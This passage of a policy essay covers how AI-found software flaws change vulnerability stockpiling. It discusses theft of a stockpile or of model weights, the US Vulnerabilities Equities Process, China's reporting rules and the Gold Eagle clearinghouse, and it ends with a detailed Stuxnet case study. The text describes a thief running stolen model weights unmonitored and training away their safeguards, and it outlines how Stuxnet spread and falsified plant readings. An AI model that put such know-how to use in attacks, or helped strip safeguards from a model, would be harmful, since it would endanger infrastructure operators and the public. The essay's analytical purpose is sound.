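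The defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported Jian to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target. If so, the NSA's silence about the flaw left an American organisation exposed to a copy of the NSA's own exploit. Under Ablon and Bogart's method, the flaw would have counted as alive throughout, since nobody had published it.

Attackers can make capture harder. Coruna checks that it is running on a real phone, stops if the owner has turned on the strictest security setting, and encrypts its later stages. Google had only parts of the kit while the kit's users were choosing their victims carefully. It recovered all the exploits after the criminals spread them across many websites, and learned their internal names because the criminals once used a version meant for the developers' testing. A holder that attacks rarely can therefore hide much of its code, though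 Buckeye seems to have succeeded with only fragments.

### Stealing the model

A holder that can find new flaws with AI doesn't need to store as many. It could keep a few tested exploits for emergencies and search for the rest when it needs them, which would leave less for a thief to copy. It might also need fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the stockpile in a given year. The yearly chance of a leak would be about 18% with 200 such people and 2% with 20. Still, the leak at Trenchant took only one person, who was senior enough to oversee the search for the culprit.

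AI also makes a stolen list of flaws more dangerous. In 2017 a description of a flaw was worth much less than a finished exploit, because few people could turn one into the other. In November 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported an AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input. Mythos Preview had already written exploits for many known Linux flaws. A thief with Anthropic's backlog and a strong model could therefore skip the search for flaws and go straight to writing exploits. Repairs would be much harder to organise than for EternalBlue, which needed a patch from one large company. The flaws in Anthropic's backlog are spread over hundreds of projects, many of them already behind with repairs.

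The most valuable thing to steal may be the model itself. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer watching and try to remove its safeguards by training it further.

When the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit, it could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix. If someone stole an AI developer's model weights, the developer could not give software makers a similar warning, because the thief would choose which programs to search and might not have found any flaws yet. Patching one flaw also would not stop the thief from using the model to look for others.

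The thief might reconstruct much of the holder's stockpile without seeing it. If Chauvin is right that different people searching with the same model get similar results, a thief who ran the obvious searches on Windows or Linux with that model would find many of the flaws the holder was keeping secret. The holder would have to assume a rival knew about those flaws, even if nobody had accessed the list.

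Running the model would cost more than using a stolen exploit, because the thief would have to pay for computing and for people who could judge the results. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, also take up a terabyte, and a transfer of that size over a monitored network is easier to notice than a few small files. But Williams used only a portable hard drive, and a terabyte fits on one.

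A stolen model's advantage would also fade as other models improved. If the model is seven months ahead of what everyone else can use, a thief who needs six months to get it running has only one month of the lead left. But the flaws found in that month could remain useful for much longer, particularly in software that nobody checks for flaws or updates.

After such a theft, the developer's best response would probably be to give software makers the same model and help them find vulnerabilities before the thief does. A company like Anthropic, which already does this through Project Glasswing, would be expanding an existing programme. A government that had kept its model secret to protect a stockpile would find the choice harder, because software makers would patch many of the vulnerabilities its own exploits rely on, along with the thief's.

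## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Governments faced a smaller version of this choice long before AI. A patch that protects a country's own hospitals and banks also protects the foreign computers its spies would like to enter. US agencies weigh the two flaw by flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. ("Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests each agency has at stake.)

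### The American procedure

The government set up the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret for four years. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, denied this. It revealed the VEP to support its claim that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The office didn't mention that the agencies had failed to follow the procedure between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that only the NSA had reviewed flaws in those years, and had done so internally.

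The White House's revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), sets the current rules. They apply when the government "obtains knowledge" of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known. The agency that knows of the flaw sends a description to an NSA-run secretariat and recommends either keeping the flaw secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes.

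The board includes the CIA, the Justice Department and US Cyber Command, which may want to use flaws, and the departments of State, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want them fixed. The NSA has both interests. Nobody from outside the government has a seat. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

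If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If the board decides to keep it, it reconsiders every year until it decides to disclose the flaw or the flaw is made public or patched. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the board has one business day to decide again. The board can also restrict how agencies use a flaw, or warn only selected organisations.

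The charter groups the considerations under four headings: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; relations with companies; and relations with other countries. Under defence, for example, the board asks how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. The board discloses a flaw by default, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But the charter doesn't assign weights to the considerations, so two officials could apply it honestly to the same flaw and disagree.

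An agency doesn't have to submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar understanding. It must still tell the board's chair that it has excluded the flaw. Zero Day explains that a seller needs such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore tends to cover flaws that other people already know about, which are among the riskiest to leave unpatched. It also lets an agency avoid a vote by buying a flaw instead of finding one.

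### What the public knows about the decisions

Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but they didn't say how many that was. The first published count appears in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it had kept in earlier years. The office could not say how many of the 39 had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

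The number of flaws the board kept and the number that bypassed it are both secret. If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions, its 29 disclosures imply that it received about 32 and kept about three. But it also released ten older flaws that year, which would have taken more than three years to accumulate at that rate. Either the board usually keeps more than three flaws a year or 2023 was an unusual year.

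Even an accurate 90% disclosure rate would reveal little about the stockpile, because an agency could disclose 90 minor flaws and keep the ten that give access to any phone. The rate also excludes purchased flaws that never came up for review, and it may count a flaw disclosed after five years of use the same as one disclosed in its first week.

The ten older flaws would be more informative if the government explained why it released them. Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and formerly worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that the board must have concluded at each earlier review that the risk had not risen enough to stop using the flaws. If outsiders knew that the board changed its mind because adversaries had found the same flaws, they would have some rare evidence about secret rediscovery. But the board may just as well have released the flaws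 because they were no longer useful.

The law requires a classified report to Congress's intelligence committees, including how many flaws were submitted to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and how many were excluded from it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on one of those committees and published the 2023 count, said the public still could not tell how often offensive agencies outvoted defensive ones. Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest of the VEP, but the administration has to notify the committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former government cybersecurity strategist, could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it.

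### Weighing the benefit against the harm

Suppose a flaw is worth B to the agency that keeps it, an adversary who used the same flaw would do harm H, and the chance of an adversary using it first is q. Keeping the flaw then costs q·H on average, and the government should keep it only if

B > q·H.

With B = 10 and H = 100, the expected harm is 5 when q is 5%. That is less than B, so the government should keep the flaw. When q is 20%, the expected harm is 20 and the government should disclose it. The answer changes at q = 10%. No board has numbers this precise, but most arguments about disclosure are about one of these three quantities.

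The chance that an adversary uses a held flaw, q, differs from the rediscovery rate. Suppose other people rediscover 13% of held flaws in a year, close to the rate Herr and colleagues found for browsers and other common software. If three-quarters of those finders report the flaw to its maker, who can then patch it, only about 3% of held flaws end up with someone who might attack. But q also includes the chance that an adversary steals the flaw, as happened with EternalBlue, or captures it. So with a rediscovery rate of 13%, q could be above or below the 10% threshold.

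AI probably raises q for flaws that a commercial model can find. Filippo Valsorda, who handled many vulnerability reports when he led security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that keeping a report confidential protects users much less than it used to, because attackers can get the same finding from their own models. He adds that attackers probably find it as hard as defenders do to separate real flaws from false alarms. If he is right, q has risen, but by less than the number of reported flaws would suggest.

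An agency could estimate part of q by experiment. After finding a flaw with its best model, it could run widely available models on the same program a few hundred times and count how often they find it. If they find it in one run out of ten, it is unlikely to stay secret. It is safer if they never find it, though a rival with a better private model or a good human expert still might.

Most of the harm, H, falls on people outside the agency, while the agency gets most of the benefit, B. If a tenth of the harm in the example fell on the agency's own systems and the rest on hospitals, companies and foreigners, an agency that counted only its own losses would compare 10 with q·10 and keep the flaw at any q below 100%. This is the best reason to give other departments a vote. Those departments still represent American interests, so harm to a British hospital counts mainly under the heading on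 foreign relations.

The harm is also difficult to estimate. Moussouris points out that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of flaws in its own products, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines, and it doesn't know how many. She doubts that the government can do better. Healey worries that this harm may be growing. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), he recalls that an investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week in 2003 because of a worm called SQL Slammer. He thinks AI may bring back a period in which most incidents are caused by flaws in widely used software rather than by careful deception.

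For this decision, H should include only harm that disclosure would prevent. If the maker has gone out of business or users can't install updates, publicly disclosing a flaw may help attackers more than users. Slow patching also weakens the case for disclosure, because attackers can learn about the flaw from a patch before every user has installed it.

Rob Joyce, who released the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that keeping some flaws secret let the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (blog post quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Daniel had made a similar case in 2014, writing that disclosure could mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. He also thought that a huge stockpile would be against the national interest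 if it left the internet vulnerable. Both men were defending a process they helped run, but a government that disclosed every flaw would lose access to some targets it could not reach any other way.

However, B also depends on whether the agency could replace the flaw. If a model can find an equally good one in a week for $20,000, the agency loses only that money and a week by disclosing the first, even if the access is extremely valuable. AI should therefore reduce B for ordinary flaws and leave it high for the few with no substitute. But abundant flaws also weaken the case for disclosure, because repairing one protects users very little if an attacker can quickly find another. The net effect on the inequality depends on the program.

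### China's reporting rules

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products doing business there to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, so the government doesn't have to search for every flaw itself. The rules also restrict publishing flaws before a patch exists, and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

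A patch usually takes much longer than two days, so the state learns of many flaws while they are still usable. If makers reported 1,000 flaws a year and took 90 days to patch each one, the ministry would know of about 240 unpatched flaws at any time. New reports would keep replacing the flaws that were patched. An intelligence service with access to the reports could use these flaws in many operations without finding any itself, though it couldn't count on any one flaw lasting for years.

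There is good evidence that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, has access to the reports. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the industry ministry shares them with other organisations, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security. There is weaker evidence that the reported flaws are used in attacks. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* attributed an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups partly to the new rules. The timing fits, but the groups might also have become better at finding flaws or bought more of them. Neither report traces a particular flaw from a maker's notification to an attack.

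An older case gives more direct evidence that intelligence officers influence what happens to reported flaws. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, was unusually slow to publish some flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The database's operators later changed the publication dates, which made the delays harder to see.

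The Chinese authorities also expect researchers to report flaws to them. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software, and reported it to the project's maintainers. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The 48-hour reporting duty applies to makers, and Alibaba had not made Log4j, so the penalty suggests that companies can't safely rely on the rule's narrow wording.

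The American process instead governs flaws the government already has and doesn't compel companies to supply them. Its default, at least officially, is disclosure. Outsiders can check very little of what either government does with a flaw before the flaw becomes public.

### Too many flaws to review one at a time

In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel called for the United States to move beyond the VEP. They argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires the government to change how it retains flaws for offensive operations. Daniel was the White House official responsible for cybersecurity when the government revived the process in 2014. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update to the VEP.

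The 2017 procedure depends on flaws arriving slowly enough for officials from several departments to discuss each one. Ari Schwartz, who runs a coalition of cybersecurity companies, described a much faster pace at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's June briefing, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). He said one software company using Mythos Preview was finding 40 flaws a day that needed urgent patches, roughly 300 times the rate two years earlier, when it needed about 50 such patches in a year.

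No public evidence shows an intelligence agency submitting flaws at that rate. But if the board received 40 a day and spent ten minutes on each, it would need almost seven hours of meetings every day. It would have to review retained flaws annually, so keeping a tenth of 10,000 submissions would add 1,000 reviews the next year. The deadlines would also leave little time to estimate q and H.

An agency might submit only the flaws it has confirmed and keep the rest as unchecked model output. The charter covers flaws the government has learned of, and it isn't clear whether an unread report from an AI agent counts as knowledge. Including such reports would overwhelm the board, but excluding them would let an agency hold thousands of probable flaws without review.

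Reviewing flaws one at a time can also miss the risk that someone steals many at once. The board might sensibly keep each of 100 flaws because the expected harm from each is low. But if all 100 leaked in one night, makers and users would have to fix them all at the same time, and the total harm could be much greater than from 100 separate leaks.

Rules for whole classes of flaws would be quicker. For instance, the government could automatically disclose any flaw that a generally available model finds in repeated tests, unless an agency names an operation that needs the flaw. This would give the board time for the difficult cases. The rule would still depend on the agencies running the tests honestly, and it would not cover purchased flaws unless it also ended their exemption.

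### Gold Eagle

The White House has so far put more public effort into getting flaws repaired than into revising the VEP. Its June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July. The Treasury houses it and gets help from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic agreed to take part, according to Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026).

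Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. Gold Eagle collects reports of AI-found flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It then notifies the software's makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Removing duplicates might save maintainers from reading the same report repeatedly, and ranking the flaws might help the people who run power stations or water systems learn which patches they need first.

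Critics interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that a new government office was the best way to do this. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also doubted that the Treasury had the necessary relationships with researchers. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them to the software's maker first, but he saw real value in the government telling people about a flaw and how to respond.

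A central collection of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". She notes that keys to CISA's cloud systems had sat in a public code repository for six months. Gold Eagle's managers may protect its reports much better than those keys were protected.

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sending flaws to the voluntary clearinghouse. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks that submit flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not published guidance on confidentiality or on how companies could take part. The 2015 law that protects companies sharing information about cyber threats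 was also due to expire on 30 September.

### Flaws that a private developer finds

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) binds only government agencies. A flaw that Anthropic finds and reports to the maintainer never enters the process, and neither would one that the company kept secret. The US government can therefore use the VEP to review an agency's decision to keep a flaw, but not the decisions of a developer that may hold many more.

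The charter does apply to a flaw that the NSA finds with Anthropic's model, because the agency made the discovery. It is less clear whether the charter applies when a company finds the flaw and tells an agency. The wording is broad enough to cover that case, unless an agreement between the company and the agency limits disclosure. Under the June order, developers can give the government early access to their models subject to nondisclosure requirements. Those requirements are presumably meant to protect the models, but the order doesn't settle whether they could also exempt flaws found during testing from the charter.

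The order doesn't mention the VEP in connection with Gold Eagle either. It requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, but does not specify whether the NSA may see the submissions or use them for espionage. If it had access, the NSA could exploit a flaw without blocking its repair, during the weeks or months before the maker finished a patch, much as China's intelligence service could with flaws reported under the 48-hour rule.

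## Stuxnet: what one state-held cyber weapon achieved

Officials who defend keeping software flaws secret can seldom point to a result that outsiders can check, and Stuxnet is the main exception. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it almost certainly targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reports the general belief that the United States and Israel developed it. Security companies publicly analysed the worm, and international inspectors were already counting the plant's centrifuges every few months. This evidence makes Stuxnet the best available test of premise 4, that a small organisation can turn secret flaws into strategic effects.

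### The plant

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, after more enrichment, a bomb. Iran's model, the IR-1, came from an old European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a specialist in industrial control system security. Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, so it built centrifuges faster than they broke and added a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. Pipes connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades.

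Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that operate machinery, worked the valves and set the rotor speeds. Engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers, and the control systems had no internet connection. The attackers therefore had to get their program onto the right Windows computer, and from there onto the controllers, without direct access to either.

### Getting in

Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the fullest early analysis, used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner thinks the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant, and relied on them to carry the worm inside on their laptops and USB sticks.

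Stuxnet used four Windows flaws for which Microsoft had no patch. One let the worm run automatically from a USB stick, and another, in the software that manages printing, let it spread to other computers on the same network. The other two gave it full control of a computer it was already running on. It also used an older flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

The attackers had also stolen signing certificates from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Companies use these certificates to vouch for their software, so Windows accepted parts of Stuxnet as legitimate. Because the two companies had offices close together, Symantec suggested that someone may have physically entered both to steal the certificates.

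Two of the four flaws weren't entirely secret, although all four are usually called zero-days. Another malicious program had used the USB flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of the printing flaw in April 2009. Microsoft patched them only in August and September 2010, after the discovery of Stuxnet. Both flaws had stayed usable for well over a year after others found them because nobody who could fix them had noticed.

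### Changing the speeds

On almost every computer it infected, Stuxnet did no physical damage. The 2009 version acted only on a particular model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (power supplies that set a motor's speed) from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm they were running at the expected speeds.

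Stuxnet ordered the motors of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges to speed up to 1,410 revolutions a second for 15 minutes. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that the IR-1's normal speed is about 1,064, and that Iran often ran it at 1,007 to reduce breakage. At 1,410, the rotor wall moves at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium can withstand only about 440 to 450. About 27 days later, Stuxnet ordered the motors to slow almost to a stop over 50 minutes and then return to normal. This took the rotors through certain speeds at which they vibrate and can break. The two attacks then alternated, about a month apart.

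The rotors may not have fully reached the commanded speeds. Albright and colleagues point out that 15 minutes might be too short to reach the top speed, and that the rotors might lose fewer than 200 revolutions a second before the slowdown ended. Langner, however, describes them slowing nearly to a standstill, loudly enough for staff to hear without ear protection.

The plant's screens would have shown normal speeds throughout. Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded earlier readings and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner describes a simpler method, in which Stuxnet suspended the controller's usual program and the screens kept displaying the last normal reading left in memory. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a number that never changed would not have looked odd.

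Langner says the playback belonged to an earlier attack, on the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version that was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and put more stress on the rotors, while showing the operators a 21-second loop of recorded normal readings. This attack affected six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Langner considers it about ten times as complex as the attack on the centrifuges' speeds. A small change to the plant's layout could have made it useless.

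### What the zero-days contributed

The Windows flaws helped Stuxnet reach the right computers, but they couldn't break a centrifuge. Langner found no zero-days in the attack on the controllers. The attackers used ordinary functions of equipment that carried out any instructions it received from an engineer's computer. They still had to know which instructions would wear out a rotor without alerting the staff.

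Few people could have known this. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant regularly, did not know which frequency converters it used, but the attackers did if Natanz was their target. Langner found the valve attack so detailed that he joked its informant might also know the chief engineer's favourite pizza toppings.

The attackers also had to test their work. Symantec thought they would have needed a copy of the control equipment. Langner argues that they must have had a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. A frontier developer with a thousand Windows zero-days would have had no way to run that test.

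The order in which the attackers added their tools supports this distinction. The 2007 version spread only through infected project files for Siemens's engineering software, so it apparently needed none of the four Windows flaws. The June 2009 version could exploit the printing flaw, but it lacked two of Stuxnet's best-known features, the USB exploit and the stolen certificates, which the attackers added in early 2010. The centrifuges that Stuxnet is supposed to have destroyed had already failed by then, so if Stuxnet did break them, it did so without either feature.

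Even so, the zero-days were probably useful. Langner suspects that the attackers made Stuxnet spread by itself because they had lost direct access to the people who used to carry it in. The exploits would then have replaced a human agent, who can be much harder to find than a software flaw.

### How many centrifuges broke

The best evidence of damage comes from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Albright and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a group that tracks nuclear programmes, used them to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. The clearest losses were in one section of 18 cascades, known as module A26:

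| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Connected but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Even without Stuxnet, up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year. At 10%, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 220 in three months. A loss of 1,000 in roughly that time is more than four times as many, so ordinary wear is a poor explanation for it.

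Several other facts point to Stuxnet. Its code includes the IR-1's normal speed and refers to groups of 164 devices, the size of an Iranian cascade. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said enemies had used software to cause problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's nuclear agency said that a virus had reached nuclear sites more than a year earlier but had done no harm. That timing fits the dates of the first infections.

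The case has gaps, however. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the frequency converters that Stuxnet checked for. A neighbouring module showed no obvious damage. Module A26 might have contained badly made centrifuges, though that wouldn't explain why they ran for months before failing. The number of cascades enriching had also started to fall by August 2009, within about two months of the first known infection that year, so either Stuxnet reached the controllers quickly or the module already had problems.

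*A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, says flatly that Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 centrifuges unusable. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation for the damage, and Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected. Stuxnet probably caused much of the damage, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

### How much time Iran lost

Iran's production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. Albright and colleagues report a significant increase between November 2009 and February 2010, after which the rate held steady for many months. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) also found steady production in the inspectors' data. But after February 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas per kilogram of product, which suggests that the centrifuges had become less efficient. Iran also stopped enrichment for a time in November 2010,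 and *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) asked whether Stuxnet was the reason. Iran could have been repairing damage or removing the worm.

By a rough calculation, 1,000 broken centrifuges would have meant little lost production. Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010. If a quarter of them had been out of action for three months, the plant would have lost about three weeks of production. If they had been out for nine months, it would have lost a little over two months of production. The true loss may have been smaller, since some of the broken centrifuges might not have been enriching uranium at the time.

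Langner nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. Most of that delay would have to come from slower expansion and from engineers searching for faults that weren't there. He thinks the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten their lives and make the engineers doubt their own competence. He argues that destroying all 4,000 wouldn't have caused a longer delay, because Iran had another 5,000 in stock. The two numbers add up to roughly what inspectors counted as installed, so his "stock" probably includes centrifuges that were already in the halls but not enriching.

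In February 2011, Albright's institute found that the attack had "rattled the Iranians", delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of replacement centrifuges, Dawn reported. But the institute also found that Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Hundreds of new machines arrived to replace those lost, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

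American officials seem to have been more impressed. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* recounts a January 2011 New York Times report that Stuxnet had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's work. In June 2012 the newspaper's reporter David Sanger published a fuller account of the secret operation, allegedly named Olympic Games. Langner guesses that Sanger spoke to five to ten senior officials, and infers from their eagerness to boast that they didn't regard the operation as a failure. The officials may have known things that inspectors did not, such as how fast Iran had planned to expand, but they also had an interest in describing the operation as a success.

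Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, used the inspectors' data to argue nearly the opposite in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She suggests that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran overall, because it exposed weaknesses that Iran could then correct and led other countries to believe that the programme had suffered a major setback while Iran quietly made progress.

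Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka conceding that growth might have been even faster without the attack. This is a large concession because a delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so rising production can't rule one out. The claim that Iran benefited overall depends on the same unknown comparison, so it is no better established than Langner's claim of a two-year delay.

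Political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet had "at best" temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran won't work here's why*. His conclusion seems closest to the inspectors' figures. Six cascades in the damaged module were still idle in August 2010, but by November Iran was feeding gas to about 1,000 more centrifuges than before. Stuxnet seems to have interrupted the plant's growth for about a year, though the interruption could have been longer if Iran had been planning to expand rapidly.

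Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme temporarily while negotiations continued. If Stuxnet was meant to gain time for diplomacy, even a short delay might have been valuable, but nobody has shown that Stuxnet made the agreement more likely.

### What the operation cost

Symantec guessed that the later version took five to ten core developers about six months, or two and a half to five person-years of work. A medium-sized company could afford that, but the guess covers only one version of a program that was in development for at least four and a half years before its discovery. It also leaves out the managers, the testers, the spying, the stolen certificates and the test cascade. Langner thinks the intelligence, the infiltration and above all the testing required a state's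 resources. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, compares Stuxnet's costs with its benefits. Slayton defines the balance between attack and defence as the value of each side's operations minus their cost. Slayton concludes from the Stuxnet case that the attacker's often claimed advantage in hacking shrinks when the target is physical equipment instead of information, and that it depends heavily on the skills of the organisations involved. A review of the article for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, contrasts the "enormous" operation with the "rather cheap" measures that protected Natanz.

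An attack can cost far more than the defence and still be worth making if the attacker values the resulting delay at more than it spent, as it might if the alternative were an air strike. But experts disagree about how much delay the damage to the centrifuges caused, so whether the operation was worth its cost is also disputed.

### How the secret ended

Somebody submitted the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malicious code, in 2007. Antivirus companies took about six more years to recognise it, because it looked much like an ordinary Siemens project. The later version, which could spread by itself, went undetected for only about a year after its first known infection in June 2009. Langner argues that its zero-days, which helped it spread, also led to its discovery, since even a careless analyst would have seen that a program with so many exploits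 was unusual.

In September 2010 Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran. Langner thinks contractors carried the worm to their other customers, whose networks were connected to still more companies. Symantec also attributes the spread to links between partner organisations. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. He says this is impossible because an infected controller held only the code for the sabotage, not the code for spreading.

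VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. By the end of September the stolen certificates were no longer valid, Microsoft had patched the USB and printing flaws, and Symantec had identified the two remaining flaws and presented a full analysis. Finding the worm had exposed four flaws and two certificates, so a holder who puts several of its best exploits into one program should expect to lose them together.

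The attackers couldn't recall Stuxnet, either. Langner found no way for them to switch off the code on controllers it had already infected, and in August Iran blocked the worm's communications with the attackers' servers.

The techniques for attacking industrial equipment remained usable longer than the Windows flaws. Because Stuxnet misused normal functions of the controllers, Siemens could not simply patch them all, and in 2013 Langner was still warning that others would copy the methods. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that somebody posted a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code online in September 2026, apparently made with the help of AI and code that analysts had already recovered. The reconstruction contains exploits for flaws that Microsoft patched long ago, and instructions for attacking a plant that is probably not the downloader's target.

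### A small group and a single plant

Stuxnet supports the idea that a secret exploit can confer power without spreading through an economy. American and Israeli industry did not have to adopt anything for it to work. It did depend on Iran's adoption of digital controllers, which Iran had installed to keep unreliable centrifuges running.

The developers were few, but they depended on spies, nuclear specialists and a test cascade that only a handful of governments could have provided. Lindsay therefore argues that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and do little to help the weak catch up. AI could have found the four Windows flaws much more cheaply, but finding them was a small part of the work. After more than four years, the attackers had probably caused one temporary delay at one plant. The delay had strategic value because it changed what Iran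 could do for a time, but the effect was modest.

Langner thinks later attackers could do more damage with less effort. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so an attacker who learns how to damage one could reuse much of that knowledge against others. An attacker who didn't care about being noticed could also skip most of the work that went into disguising Stuxnet. A crude attack on many substations at once might cause a wider grid failure, while an elaborate attack on one would achieve almost nothing. In 2013 he admitted that he couldn't explain why America's adversaries hadn't tried this.

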